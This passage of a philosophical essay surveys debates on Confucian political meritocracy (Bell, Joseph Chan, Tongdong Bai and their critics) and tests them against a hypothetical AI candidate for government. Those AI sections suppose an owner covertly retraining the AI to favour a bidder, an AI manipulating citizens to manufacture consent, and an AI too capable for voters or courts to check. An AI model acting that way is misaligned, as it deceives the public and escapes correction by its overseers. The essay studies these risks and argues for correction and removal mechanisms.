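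Bell finds legitimacy the hardest problem. China's government now relies on nationalism, economic performance and the appeal of meritocracy itself, and he does not expect these to be enough in future. He proposes a referendum in which the people would approve a more open form of meritocracy, with more freedom of speech but without elections for top leaders. In the book, the approval would last for about fifty years, long enough to recruit and train a generation of leaders, though in 2017 he mentions thirty. He argues that a strong yes vote would let the government relax its controls, and that opinion polls could not do this because the government manages them too closely.

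The philosopher Luigi Caranti called the proposal "grotesque" because Bell had not said what would happen if people voted no. Bell accepts that the ballot might have to name electoral democracy as the alternative, as in Chile in 1988, when voters refused General Pinochet another term. He also agrees with Caranti that the party would never allow it. Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union also worried him. He now suggests that voters should first pass a simple multiple-choice test on the options, written by independent experts, but this would let the state exclude some of the people whose consent it is asking for.

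Huang Yushun (2018), in *A Critical Discussion of Daniel A. Bell's Political Meritocracy*, finds Bell's model contradictory. Bell presents meritocracy as an alternative to democracy, then says that it needs the rule of law, free speech and political participation to survive. Bell could reply that a country can have all of these without electing its president. But Bell relies on the party to introduce them, although each would weaken its power.

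### The end of term limits

In his 2018 reply to critics, Bell says that China has developed mechanisms against the abuse of power, "such as collective leadership and term and age limits", but that these are not sufficient. By then China was removing the term limit on its presidency. The 1982 constitution had allowed a president two consecutive five-year terms, and on 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress deleted this limit by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. The more powerful post of party leader had never had a formal limit, but recent leaders had given up both posts after about ten years. Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023. In ChinaTalk's *Why China Stopped Liberalizing*, the economist Yasheng Huang counts the end of term limits and of mandatory retirement among Xi's main departures from the rules of Deng Xiaoping, who led China's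 reforms after Mao.

In a footnote to his sentence about term limits, Bell concedes that recent developments in China "are not encouraging" and points out that elected politicians in Turkey, Hungary and the United States also abuse their power. He probably had the amendment in mind, but he does not name it. The Chinese version of the reply, in the sixth 2018 issue of the journal *Wen Shi Zhe*, keeps both the sentence and the footnote.

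By 2026 Bell had become more pessimistic. In his response to reviewers, he says China is moving in the wrong direction, with more centralisation and more rigid obedience to orders from above. As a dean in 2022, he had to enforce lockdowns that he thought were bound to fail. One reviewer, Yao, had objected that political meritocracy has no mechanism to stop a charismatic leader from becoming a tyrant. Bell answers that China still has "some form of collective leadership", though he admits that outsiders don't know whether the top leader's colleagues argue with him or just agree.

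Bell does not mention term limits there. Anyone could check whether a leader had exceeded a term limit, but only insiders know whether leadership is collective. Bell expects things to improve when a more open-minded generation takes over, and says that almost every Chinese person under fifty he has met wants more openness. He may be right, but without fixed terms nobody can say when that generation will take over.

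### Does promotion follow merit?

Bell's defence also depends on whether China promotes its better officials. Economists and political scientists have tested this mostly by checking whether leaders of places with fast economic growth rise further than other leaders.

Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, studied 254 party secretaries and governors in 28 provinces between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provincial economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs. Average growth over a leader's whole time in office mattered more than growth in any one year. This suggests that the party judged officials on a long record, much as Bell would want.

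Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, reached a very different result for more senior officials. They compiled the careers of members of the Central Committee, the several hundred senior officials from whom the top leadership comes. The party reveals only part of its internal ranking, so they estimated the rest with a statistical model. They found no evidence that good economic growth had earned anyone a higher rank at any of the party congresses they examined after the start of reform. Ties to top leaders helped, as did education and the revenue an official's province collected.

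Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *Political Selection in China*. They used the career histories of provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009 to identify those who had once worked alongside a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. Economic growth improved the promotion chances of leaders with such a connection more than those of leaders without one. They argue that a top leader who promotes someone capable risks being replaced by him one day, and so will promote only a person whose loyalty he trusts, which means a competent official without connections may not be promoted.

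Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, compared county, prefectural and provincial leaders using data from 1999 to 2007. They found that economic performance counted for more in promotions at lower levels than at higher ones, even after they accounted for political connections. This fits poorly with Bell's principle that the need for meritocratic selection grows with each higher level of government.

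All four studies show correlations, which could mislead in either direction. An official with powerful friends may get a province that was about to boom anyway, and local officials help produce the growth figures their superiors use to judge them. Growth is also a narrow measure of merit, and none of the studies measures virtue.

Bell himself makes the point about narrowness, in reply to a commentator who cited research of this kind. He counts emotional intelligence as part of merit and argues that senior officials need allies to get things done. The importance of loyalty and patronage near the top might therefore show that meritocracy "is working well".

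This reply goes too far. If promotion for growth and promotion for having the right friends both show merit, it is hard to imagine a finding that would count against the theory. An official may have allies because he is persuasive or because he once served under the right man, and only the first is a political skill. Bell's more recent view fits the studies better. In 2026 he says the system selects best at the middle levels, where ability and performance matter more than loyalty to official ideology. But he now treats loyalty as a rival to merit and has conceded that his model works less well near the top, where his argument most depends on it.

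### Zhang Qianfan's objections

Zhang Qianfan, a law professor at Peking University, published a long critique of the book in 2020. Bell and Zhang (2025) continue the argument as a dialogue in *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?* Zhang denies that political meritocracy is a separate kind of government. He argues that electoral democracy is, on the whole, the best way to get good government and prevent abuses of power, so anyone who cares about merit should support elections.

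Bell grants that elections began as a meritocratic check on sortition, the choice of leaders by lot, which he calls pure democracy because everyone has the same chance of being chosen. But he thinks Zhang combines a gloomy view of human nature with utopian hopes for politics, and compares the worst of Chinese reality with the best that elections might achieve. He would rather compare ideal with ideal, or China as it is with other large countries at a similar level of development. In his 2017 article he had already named India and Indonesia as electoral democracies with more corruption than China.

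That is a fair demand, and Nathan had made much the same complaint about Bell. But the demand does not address whether the government or the people it serves should decide what counts as merit. Voters in an election apply their own idea of merit, however badly informed, while in Bell's system the Organization Department applies the party's idea in private. A citizen who thinks the department rewards obedience and calls it virtue has no way to overrule it.

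The two also disagree about the purpose of the state, including whether it should give adult citizens moral instruction. Bell's remedy for corruption depends on moral education, which will do little to restrain someone with great power if Zhang is right to be pessimistic about human nature. Both think Confucians should now test their theories against real politics. On the narrower question of whether China's best officials reach the top, the promotion studies support Zhang more than Bell.

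### Franz Mang on betrayal

Mang argues in *Political Meritocracy and Its Betrayal* that a meritocracy without a firm commitment to democracy tends to become oppressive. He models his argument on that of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who showed how dictators had used the idea of "true" freedom to justify forcing people to obey. Mang thinks meritocracy lends itself to the same abuse. Rulers say the country needs the best people in charge, and then treat anyone who opposes them as an obstacle to everyone's welfare. He calls this a betrayal because such rulers usually promise that each person will benefit.

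Mang's examples include the Uyghurs whom China has held in "re-education" camps and the more than 1.4 million people displaced by the Three Gorges Dam. When Bell points to the hundreds of millions who have escaped poverty, Mang replies that a total does not justify what the state did to particular people. He also accuses Bell of caring only about the total. That seems unfair, since many of those who escaped poverty had been among the worst off in China, though their higher incomes do not compensate the Uyghurs held in camps.

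Mang also explains how the oppression grows. A government that intends never to lose power has to suppress its opponents. Suppression makes people resentful, some of them retaliate, and the government cites the retaliation as a reason for more suppression. Bell describes something similar inside the party in recent years. He writes that the campaign against corruption removed millions of officials and damaged the careers of others, so the leaders made many enemies and became more paranoid and repressive. He also blames the revival of Marxist ideology and pressure from the United States. He still treats the repression as a phase, whereas Mang would expect it from any government that intends never to lose power.

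Mang concedes that, in theory, meritocracy need not be oppressive. He also accepts that Hong Kong before 1997 was free without being democratic, but points out that it was not under single-party rule. Its governor answered to ministers in London, who could lose an election. Mang wants to compare each system at its worst, rather than like with like as Bell does. His comparison seems more useful for deciding who should hold power for fifty years, because people need to know what they could do if the choice went wrong.

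### An owner, no rivals and one vote

Bell's *The China Model* is not about machines, and he says elsewhere that machines should serve humans. But by the standards of his theory, the AI candidate is unusually well qualified, because its record in the province is the kind he wants national leaders to have. The three problems he identifies are a better guide than that record to what could go wrong.

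The AI candidate has no children to place in good jobs and no use for a villa, so it lacks the ordinary motives for corruption, but the company that owns it may have many. Suppose the candidate decides which firm will run the province's hospitals, and the company has a stake in one of the bidders. Without bribing anyone, the company could adjust the system's training so that the candidate gave slightly more weight to that bidder's strengths, and each decision would still look reasonable.

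Bell's remedies fit this case badly. A higher salary would have no effect on the candidate, and its moral education would be its training, which the owner controls. Independent supervision would still help, provided the supervisors could inspect changes to the system as well as its decisions. Bell also proposes a clearer separation of economic and political power, which would help by barring the owner from doing business anywhere the candidate governs. Without such a rule, the candidate would produce an extreme form of Bell's tyranny of the minority, with a single company in place of the rich.

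Ossification could be worse than in a human hierarchy. Bell's leaders learn to govern by running counties and provinces, and he believes that ambitious people will accept the long training only if it leads somewhere. If the candidate held the top office indefinitely, a talented twenty-five-year-old would have little reason to start, and she would have nowhere to learn if it ran the provinces too. After thirty years the country might keep the candidate only because nobody else knew how to do the job. To avoid this, the state would have to reserve some provinces for human governors, even where the candidate would do better.

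Bell's experiments at the middle levels of government would also be less useful, because they depend on different people trying different things, and copies of one system might all produce the same solutions. For the same reason, a committee of copies would not provide the collective leadership that Bell now relies on.

The candidate could win a referendum, perhaps easily after ten good years, but Bell's fifty-year mandate suits a party much better. Voters who approve a party expect its leaders to change, and they approve a known way of choosing the next ones. A vote for the candidate would approve a particular system, which its owner might soon replace with a new version, and it is not clear that the voters' consent would cover that version.

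They would also need a way to withdraw their consent. Caranti's question about what happens after a no vote is harder to answer here, because the alternative on the ballot might no longer exist by the end of a long mandate. A shorter mandate of perhaps five years would help, with the candidate's authority ending automatically unless the people renewed it. Human officials would have to be ready to take over on that date, and neither the candidate nor its owner could have any power to change it. Writing these rules into a constitution might not be enough, since China's presidential term limit was in its constitution and was removed when the leader it restricted wanted to stay in office.

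## Joseph Chan's account of authority as service

Bell proposes a referendum because he doubts that a meritocracy can stay legitimate without one. Joseph Chan, in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), gives the people a more basic role by making their willing acceptance part of what authority is.

A perfectionist theory judges political institutions by how well they promote the good of the people who live under them. The philosopher Steven Wall, who reviewed *Confucian Perfectionism* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Chan's summary of the early Confucian view of the good life: material well-being, moral self-cultivation and virtuous social relationships. Chan thinks that competitive elections and civil rights serve this good today, and Jin lists him among the Confucian democrats, not the meritocrats. But he also has something in common with the meritocrats, because he wants a second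 legislative chamber that voters do not elect.

### Nobody owns the right to rule

Chan denies that anyone owns the people or the right to rule them, unlike the animals in Mencius's story about the herdsman, which belong to someone else. Some scholars interpret the Mandate of Heaven as a grant of property, either to the ruler, who receives the land and the people on it, or to the people, who receive their territory and a basic moral right to rule it. Both interpretations treat authority as something an owner can hold and pass on. Chan calls this *dominium*, the Latin word for ownership, and rejects both. He thinks the Mandate confers only *imperium*, the right to make and carry out laws within a territory, and only while the ruler can protect and promote the people's well-being. This fits Mencius's judgement that the ruler of Yan could not give his state away.

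Chan calls his alternative the "service conception" of authority, a term he borrows from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Mencius ranked the people first, the altars of earth and grain second, and the ruler last. Xunzi wrote that "Heaven established the lord for the sake of the people". Chan combines these ideas into two hierarchies, one of power, in which the ruler stands above the people, and one of worth, in which the people stand above the ruler's office. The office ranks lower in worth because it matters only for what it does for the people, who matter in themselves. The ruler still has worth as a person, as everyone does, and Chan wants his relationship with the people to be ethical and not merely useful.

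If political power must benefit people to be justified, then neither a king nor an electorate has a natural right to rule. Many democrats will dislike this conclusion. Chan compares political rights to police powers, which officers have because using them properly protects the public. A citizen who votes takes a small part in ruling, so her power to vote must also be justified by how it benefits people.

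Chan thinks a ruler has to be good enough, with a record to show it, but need not be the best person available. He cites a passage from the *Chunqiu fanlu*, a Confucian text traditionally dated to the Han dynasty, in which Heaven gives the Mandate to someone virtuous enough to bring the people peace and contentment, and takes it back from a ruler whose vices seriously harm them. Nobody should remove a ruler just because someone better has appeared, Chan argues, because constant changes of leader cause confusion and weaken government. That makes sense, but it leaves room for a ruler who is not good enough to appoint and not quite bad enough to remove. The elections that Chan defends would partly solve this problem, since voters can dismiss a government that is merely disappointing.

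### Willing acceptance

Chan holds that good results are not enough for authority, so a competent ruler whom everyone obeyed out of fear would lack it. In a passage that Chiu (2017) quotes in *Democracy without Autonomy*, Chan writes that ability alone does not make the relationship "truly authoritative", which also requires "the willing acceptance of his rule by the people". Force and official rank cannot produce this acceptance. The ruler has to earn it, and the people's submission has to be sincere.

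Chan's ideal is one of mutual commitment, in which rulers care for the people and govern in a trustworthy way, and the people willingly endorse and support them.

Chan values this relationship in itself as well as for its effects. He writes that the Confucian masters saw it as "ethically valuable and satisfying in itself", and he builds this view into his own theory. He also claims that willing acceptance is part of authority, so a ruler without it may have power and good policies but still lack full authority. Someone could accept this claim about authority without agreeing that the relationship is valuable in itself.

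Suppose two countries have equally good hospitals, courts and incomes. In one, the leaders care about the people, who trust them. In the other, the leaders are efficient but indifferent, and people obey because they see no point in resisting. On Chan's view the first country is better governed, because the relationship between leaders and people matters apart from its effects.

### What to do when virtue fails

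Actual rulers are often not good enough to deserve this trust, and the Confucian classics give little guidance on how to find better ones. The philosopher David Wong explains in *Institutional Structures and Idealism of Character* that Chan responds by keeping mutual commitment as the ideal and looking for arrangements that can cope with bad rulers while still bringing politics closer to that ideal.

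The early Confucians relied on rites for this. A rite gives concrete instructions about how to behave, others praise people who follow it and condemn those who don't, and with enough practice a person may come to feel the respect it expresses. Chan thinks rites stop working when leaders are immune to shame or nobody trusts them, or when people no longer share the meanings the rites depend on. He turns instead to institutions, whose "business side," as he calls it, consists of rules backed by penalties. A good institution's rules also express a purpose, as a university's should express the value of free inquiry, and people who work under them may come to share that purpose.

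For Chan, elections are mainly a way for voters to select public-spirited and trustworthy leaders. They also let voters dismiss corrupt and incompetent ones, and they give politicians with mixed motives another reason to do the right thing. In Mansbridge's terms, Chan puts accountability by selection first and keeps sanction as a support. Wong adds that elections have their own rites. At his polling place, candidates for local office come up to him, shake his hand and ask for his vote. He especially likes this when he already knows he will vote for someone else, because he gets to meet an opponent as a human being.

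Chan describes human rights as "an instrumental fallback apparatus" for when virtuous relationships break down. He thinks people in an ideal Confucian society would not need them, and that introducing them there could make good relationships worse. A husband and wife who settled every disagreement by citing their legal rights would have a bad marriage, though the rights would matter a great deal if one of them became violent. He includes civil and political rights in this fallback, but not social and economic ones.

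Wall reports that Chan defends democracy for both instrumental and expressive reasons, so elections are more than a fallback for when rulers fail. People with perfect rulers would never need to invoke a right against torture, but they might still want to vote to show that they accepted those rulers.

### A second chamber

Democratic institutions have their own problems, and Chan gathers much evidence of them from the United States. Wong adds research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who compared the policies that Americans at different income levels wanted with what the president and Congress did. Gilens found that when the richest tenth disagreed with other people, the richest tenth got their way. Wong also cites Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who argue that campaigning and governing call for opposite habits of mind. Candidates have to draw sharp contrasts and stand firm, but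 legislators have to compromise, and less compromising members of their own party can use that against them.

Chan concludes that "it is people, not institutions, that count". He admits that he seems to have argued in a circle. He turned to democratic institutions because rulers lacked virtue, and found that the institutions also need virtuous people to work well.

Chan proposes two ways to get them. The first is moral education for all citizens in virtues such as respect, sincerity, civility and commitment to the common good. He thinks schools should teach these virtues as part of living well, since many people care more about being a good person than a good citizen.

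The second is a chamber of the legislature whose members have already shown virtue and competence. People who have seen them work would choose them. Voters know most politicians from speeches and advertisements, but someone who has worked beside an official for ten years knows whether she admits her mistakes and how she treats her staff. For Chan, the chamber's most important function is moral education, because its members would show the public what good leaders are like. Voters might then expect more of the politicians they elect.

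This proposal would give some people more political power than others. Chan can accept that because he does not treat political equality as a principle of political morality. Wall compares the chamber to the United States Senate as its founders designed it, and to John Stuart Mill's plans for giving the educated more influence.

Bell worries that an elected chamber would overshadow the other chamber. This matters less for Chan's proposal, because the members of his chamber can set an example without much power. Still, the ablest people may not want to join a chamber that decides nothing. A greater danger is that colleagues will choose their friends or people who have been loyal to them. The studies of promotion in China suggest that this risk is real. The elected chamber would limit the damage but not prevent it.

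Wong likes the proposal for a second chamber and suggests drawing members from the civil service. He thinks many idealistic young people would rather work for an environmental or housing agency than raise money and run for office. But he doubts that the United States could ever adopt one, because it would have to amend its constitution and too many powerful people would lose out.

### Too little democracy or too much

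Chiu thinks Chan's defence of democracy depends on the value of letting people choose, which he plays down. She asks what a Confucian government should do when citizens vote for a policy that will harm them all. She argues that civility is no reason to let the vote stand, because civility is about good relations between people. Citizens may not learn from the mistake either, because they feel the effects of their own votes so faintly. The debate before the vote might have made them more patient and humble, but the outcome will ultimately matter more to a Confucian, who believes that some lives are objectively better than others. Chiu concludes that if Chan would let at least some of these votes stand, he must think people's choices have some value in themselves.

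Chan's book contains part of an answer. He accepts that personal autonomy is valuable in modern life, but treats it as one value among several, which people's well-being can outweigh. He could also argue from his own account of acceptance that a government that cancels every vote it considers foolish will soon lose the people's willing acceptance, and with it a relationship he values in itself. This answer seems better to me, but it concedes most of what Chiu wants. Acceptance is willing only if people could have refused, so Chan has to protect their freedom to refuse even when they would be wrong to use it.

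Jin defends a "leadership democracy" in which a Confucian elite must respect people's choice of rulers before it tries to improve their morals. Chan's case for elections is easier to undermine, because it would become much weaker if another system served people better and also won their acceptance.

Wall raises a different objection about rights. If people need human rights only when relationships have broken down, he argues, then they do not have these rights simply because they are human. He would drop the term and speak of individual rights that Confucians can support in less than ideal conditions. Chan could accept this change without losing much, since people would have the same protection.

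Jin reports that Confucian meritocrats, by contrast, think the triumph of democracy threatens what makes Confucianism appealing. Tong, in *Confucian Republicanism, Party Democracy, and Democratic Meritocracy*, makes a more specific objection to Elton Chan, another philosopher who wants to combine Confucian virtue with modern institutions. Modern democracy works through political parties, which need strong partisans, and Tong considers strong partisanship deeply problematic for a Confucian.

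This objection applies to Joseph Chan too, because competitive elections on a national scale usually involve parties. Wong cites a 2014 survey in which 27% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw the other party as a threat to the nation's well-being. These voters and the other party's leaders seem unlikely to trust each other as Chan's ideal requires. His second chamber is a partial remedy, since its members would not have to campaign, but it would not directly affect the parties in the elected chamber.

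Wall also doubts that Chan can promote Confucian values without promoting Confucianism. Because citizens believe different things, Chan wants the state to promote particular goods, such as benevolence and public spirit, for reasons that anyone could share, rather than endorse Confucianism as a complete doctrine. Wall replies that these words get their content from the Confucian tradition and are too vague to guide policy without it. One official might think benevolence requires generous welfare payments, while another thinks it requires teaching people to do without them.

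Wong is more hopeful. He points out that people with different moralities often share values but rank them differently. Many Americans, for example, put individual rights first but also care about family and community. These shared values may be enough for moral education, where a teacher can discuss hard cases without settling them, but a legislator has to decide whether to make the payments.

### The AI candidate and the empty office

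The AI candidate's record easily meets Chan's requirement that a ruler serve the people's well-being. Chan also denies that anyone can own political authority, so the company that built the candidate may own its software and servers but not the right to govern the province. A foreign investor who bought the candidate would not acquire that right either.

Chan treats political office as an instrument, but he wants the person who holds it to have an ethical relationship with the people. If a machine cannot care about anyone, its office is in effect empty, because the people have nobody to have that relationship with. So a machine would not be an ideal ruler for Chan merely because the people could treat it purely as an instrument.

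Whether a machine can have *ren* is a larger question, but some parts of commitment are easier to judge. A committed governor keeps serving the people when it requires personal sacrifice, and they can expect him to care about the same things next year. It is hard to say what would count as a sacrifice for an AI candidate. Its owner could also retrain it over a weekend, after which it might pursue different aims under the same name, so the people cannot rely on its commitment.

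The engineers could try to make the AI candidate's aims permanent, but then nobody could correct any that turned out to be wrong. Voters don't face this choice with a human minister, because nobody can rewrite her character and they can still dismiss her. It would be safer to leave the candidate's aims open to correction by the same independent body that can remove it. The members of that body could be committed to the people in Chan's sense, but the people would then be placing much of their trust in those members and not in the candidate.

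The people cannot see inside the candidate any more than they can see inside a human ruler, so Chan can hardly make inspection a condition of willing acceptance. What they believe they are accepting matters more. If they accept the candidate because they think it cares about them, and it doesn't, their acceptance is sincere but rests on a mistake. If they know that it may not care and accept it for its results, their acceptance may be willing and well informed, but it is much like relying on a lift. People are annoyed when a lift breaks down, but they don't feel betrayed. Such reliance might be enough for authority on Chan's wording, but it would not amount to the mutual commitment that he values in itself.

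The candidate might also manufacture acceptance. If it wrote to every citizen each week, it could learn which messages won each of them over. A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin that Wong recommends for other purposes, could check for this. The organisers question a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a weekend to talk in small groups and question competing experts. Then they ask the same questions again. In past polls, the group's answers changed significantly on more than two-thirds of the attitude questions. A poll about the candidate would need briefing papers that it had not written and experts who wanted to replace it. If support fell sharply over the weekend, the earlier acceptance probably depended on what people had not heard.

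Chan's protective institutions would have less effect on the candidate than on a human ruler. A human minister may absorb a parliament's values over years of working in it, and may also fear losing her seat. The candidate would absorb those values only if its engineers trained it to, and would fear losing office only if it wanted to stay. Its superior ability would matter most for enforcement. Voters can dismiss a bad government only if they notice that it is bad, and a court can overturn an unfair decision only if the judges recognise that the arguments for it are unsound. A ruler far abler than the voters and judges could defend almost anything convincingly. Chan's fallback also depends on people realising that virtue has failed, which they might never do under such a ruler.

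Rights are most likely to survive when a person of ordinary ability can check whether they are being respected. Any lawyer can tell whether a prisoner has appeared before a human judge, but very few people could tell whether one of the candidate's budgets was fair to a poor district. This is one reason to put civil rights first, as Chan does, though the poor district would still need protection.

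The second chamber could help with such cases if its members were human and, like Huang's schools, it had its own analysts. The candidate would be a poor choice for a seat there because members are supposed to teach by example. A citizen can learn much more from an official who refused a bribe when she badly needed the money than from a machine that has no use for money.

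## Tongdong Bai's hybrid regime

Tongdong Bai thinks most voters cannot judge national policy well, so he wants a chamber of people selected on merit to share in governing. Chan, by contrast, expects his second chamber to do most of its good by example. In *Against Political Equality* (2019), Bai equates democracy with one person, one vote, and proposes limiting it to protect what he values in liberal democracy, human rights and the rule of law.

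Bai reads Confucius and Mencius as political thinkers as well as moralists. In a September 2026 interview in MO* Magazine, *A dose of Confucianism can protect the rule of law from populism*, he compares them to Machiavelli, Locke and Montesquieu, who also wrote while a feudal order was disappearing.

### The trouble with one person, one vote

*Is Confucian Political Meritocracy a Viable Alternative to Democracy?* (Tang, 2022) summarises four faults that Bai finds in electoral democracy. In Bai's view, electoral democracy breeds hatred of elites and of government itself, neglects people who have no vote, overlooks minorities and the powerless, and relies on voters who are often irrational. The list overlaps with Bell's four tyrannies. Bai explains these faults with a view he finds in Mencius, that working people cannot make sound political decisions because they follow their own narrow interests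 or fall for demagogues.

One of his main examples is the failure of the United States to deal with climate change. Patten answers in *Democracy or Hierarchy?* that the United States is a poor example of pure democracy. Its Senate, Electoral College and Supreme Court can all frustrate a majority, public policy puts obstacles in the way of poor and minority voters, and the richest people and companies dominate public debate. The failure may therefore come from too little democracy.

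Patten also complains that Bai describes democracy as it is and meritocracy as it ought to be, much as Nathan complained about Bell. Patten would ask how likely each ideal is to come about, and what people would be left with if it didn't. He thinks a corrupt democracy is at least tolerable, while a corrupt hierarchy is really bad.

### Equal in potential, unequal in achievement

Mencius thought that anyone could become an ideal human being, but that few manage it. Bai concludes that the state should do everything it can to help people develop, and that those who succeed should have more say for as long as others don't. He does not say that some people are born to rule. He tells MO* Magazine that Plato did, by sorting people according to the metal in them at birth.

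The interviewer asks Bai about Abraham Lincoln's formula of government of, by and for the people. Bai says that "for the people" is abundantly clear in Confucianism, because a leader must provide for people's basic needs, but that government by the people, which universal suffrage symbolises, does not fit. He says only that one can argue about government "of the people". Sungmoon Kim, who reviewed the book alongside Patten, attributes a firmer position to him, in which Bai accepts rule for and of the people and rejects only rule by them.

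Tang quotes the Confucian scholar Liang Qichao (1873–1929), who described Chinese political thought in nearly the same terms. Liang wrote that it had dealt at length with government "of" and "for" the people but hardly at all with government "by" the people, though he called this its weakness.

Tang also denies that unequal achievement is simply a fact of life. People may judge politics badly because someone controls their media, they lack reliable information, or they have never had the right to discuss policy openly. In that case they need more democracy. Bai can grant much of this, since the state he proposes must help everyone develop. But that obligation is awkward for him, because the elite would be responsible for educating the citizens whose ignorance justifies its power.

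Patten questions the step from better results to a right to rule. Bai holds that the state's legitimacy lies in serving the people. If serving the people means serving only their interests outside politics, such as income and health, Bai has assumed from the start that they have no interest in how decisions are made. If it includes that interest too, he has to show that the better results of hierarchy outweigh it, and Patten doesn't think he has. It is also unclear which results count. Bai mentions economic growth several times, but people disagree about how much growth is worth, and settling such disagreements is part of a government's job.

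### Compassion among strangers

Bai's elite must care about people they will never meet. Under the old Zhou order, a lord governed a small community whose leading families he knew, and ritual and kinship could hold it together. The larger states that replaced that order consisted mostly of strangers. Bai finds a new bond for them in Mencius 2A6, in which an onlooker feels alarm for a child about to fall into a well, even though the child could be anyone's.

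Mencius then calls this feeling one of four beginnings of virtue. Compassion grows into humaneness, shame into rightness, deference into ritual propriety, and the sense of right and wrong into wisdom. He says everyone has these beginnings, just as everyone has four limbs, and he compares their growth to a fire that has just caught or a spring that has just broken through. Bai's view of equality fits this passage closely, since everyone has the beginnings but people differ in how far they develop them.

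This kind of compassion is partial. In *The global order must be rebuilt without the fantasy of equality*, Bai argues that real love grows from intimate bonds and loses its feeling when people try to extend it equally to all humanity. He thinks we should care for everyone, but unequally. This is more realistic than asking a minister to love a billion people as she loves her daughter. But it also means that a government needs law as well as compassion, since the same minister may have to award a contract that her daughter's company wants.

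### Two chambers

Bai proposes democracy at the local level and a mixture of democracy and meritocracy above it, as Tan (2021) notes in a review of Bai's book. Bell's vertical model also puts democracy at the bottom, but Bai keeps an elected chamber in the national legislature. In the version Patten describes, voters elect the lower house, and members of the upper house qualify by examination or experience. Bai offers this arrangement as an illustration, and others could also satisfy his theory.

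The elected house gives the people a voice against a complacent elite. The upper house checks the voters, especially when a majority would sacrifice people who have no vote. Bai describes this as reviving the good side of aristocracy, in the old sense of rule by the excellent.

How much power voters have depends largely on which house has the last word. According to Tang, members of the lower house would need the upper house's approval before taking their seats, and only the upper house could check the central government. If so, the lower house would have almost no power. Bell, by contrast, expected the elected house to dominate. Each may be right about a different version of the regime. Britain's House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911, roughly as Bell would predict where voters can put pressure on an unelected house. A constitution that shielded the upper house from such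 pressure would produce the result that worries Tang.

Bai insists that his regime firmly establishes human rights and the rule of law. In *A Moderate, A-metaphysical, and Hierarchical Proposal to Save Liberal Orders* (2022), he even argues for more rights than are allowed by liberal neutrality, the principle that the state should not favour any one idea of the good life. Tang thinks Bai's liberalism has limits, because he supports civil liberties only as far as they leave room for meritocracy. But Bai also needs these liberties, because the upper house will not find out that people are unhappy if they cannot complain in public.

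### What the people can judge

Bai does not entirely dismiss ordinary people's judgement. Branko Milanovic's *The order of inequality* quotes a passage in which Bai writes that the masses can tell whether they are satisfied with the regime and its policies, but cannot make the decisions that would keep them satisfied. Kim quotes another passage in which Bai says they also cannot tell which policies satisfied them.

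A farmer whose village has had two bad years knows that her family ate less and that the relief grain came a month late. She may have no idea whether to blame a tariff, a badly sited dam or the weather, and a politician who promises to abolish the tariff might win her vote without helping her. On Bai's view, the government should take her complaint very seriously but give much less weight to her opinion of the tariff.

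Tiwald found a similar role for the people in Mencius. Bai improves on that role by giving the people elections and rights they can use to say whether they are satisfied.

But satisfaction with a government, unlike hunger, depends partly on what people think the government could have done. The farmer may forgive the late grain if she believes the neighbouring provinces got none. So even the judgement that Bai leaves to the people includes beliefs about causes and alternatives, which others can influence.

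### Who chooses the worthy

Milanovic, an economist known for his work on inequality, asks who will decide who is fit for the upper house. He wonders whether the right to rule will go to people with high test scores or to people who know the ancient poets. Public spirit is harder to define than either, and those already in office have a motive to define it as whatever qualities they have. He compares them to medieval knights, who thought pedigree and skill with a sword were the highest virtues.

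Bai's hierarchy also depends on everyone having the same chance to rise. Milanovic points out that this equality fails by the second generation, because the children of the elite start with better chances than their peers. He expects a small group to end up controlling the regime, with members who owe their places to family, friendship and patronage. Hominh (2022), in *In Defense of Political Equality*, similarly argues that the culture and moral psychology of capitalism would probably turn Bai's meritocracy into an unjust oligarchy.

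Patten adds that whoever selects the members and judges their performance will gain tremendous power, and that loyalty to the selector's goals will soon matter more than anything else. The studies of promotion in China give this prediction some support. Elected politicians also help their children and reward loyalty, but voters who are tired of a political dynasty can vote it out. Milanovic complains that Bai never explains exactly when the people may remove a regime that fails them, or whether they may use violence to do so.

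Bai's theory of international relations has the same difficulty. He lets "civilised" states use force against "barbarous" ones that tyrannise or neglect their people. Milanovic observes that a liberal democracy could class Bai's ideal state as barbarous for rejecting rule by the people, and cite Bai's own rules to justify overthrowing it.

### What elections tell a government

In *The Limits of Confucian Political Meritocracy*, Ziliotti (2024) argues that even an upper house of moral and competent leaders would be unlikely to make the right decisions without a great deal of information from everyone else. In an industrial society whose members hold different values, the relevant knowledge is scattered among them. She thinks democratic institutions are crucial for identifying shared problems and working out how to solve them. In her view, meritocrats vary too little in what they know and how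 they think, underestimate what elections contribute to knowledge, and ask more of voters than democracy requires.

A chamber of excellent economists might not include anyone who has waited for a night bus with a sleeping child. If the governing party loses seats all along the bus route, it learns about a problem it had not thought to ask about, even though none of the voters could have drawn up a better timetable.

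Bai can partly answer this, because the elected house and civil liberties in his regime would provide much of this information. Ziliotti's argument therefore counts more heavily against a regime with no national elections. But elections also give politicians a reason to act on what they learn, because they may lose their jobs if they don't. Members of Bai's upper house could see the same election results without changing their policies.

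Ziliotti considers her argument consistent with the Confucian idea that good government provides for the people's well-being. The argument concerns what rulers need to know to serve the people, so Bai can hardly dismiss it as foreign to the tradition.

### Would people put up with it?

Tang doubts that a country like China could accept the hybrid regime. Tang follows the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville in treating equality as a hypothesis on which people build institutions, whether or not it is true. Late Qing reformers, and then the Communist Party, made equality the working assumption of Chinese politics. Inequality persists, but nobody can openly defend it by claiming that some people are naturally superior. Citizens under Bai's regime would have to live in an egalitarian world and a hierarchical one at the same time, and would feel its limits on the popular will as a loss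 of freedom.

Tang says this is why the party never uses the language of political meritocracy. That is hard to reconcile with Bell, who counts the appeal of meritocracy among the government's sources of legitimacy and cites surveys showing support for it. Bai can also reply that he ranks people by achievement, not by nature. Most people accept that a surgeon has to qualify, although a patient can usually refuse an operation, unlike a citizen who is subject to a law.

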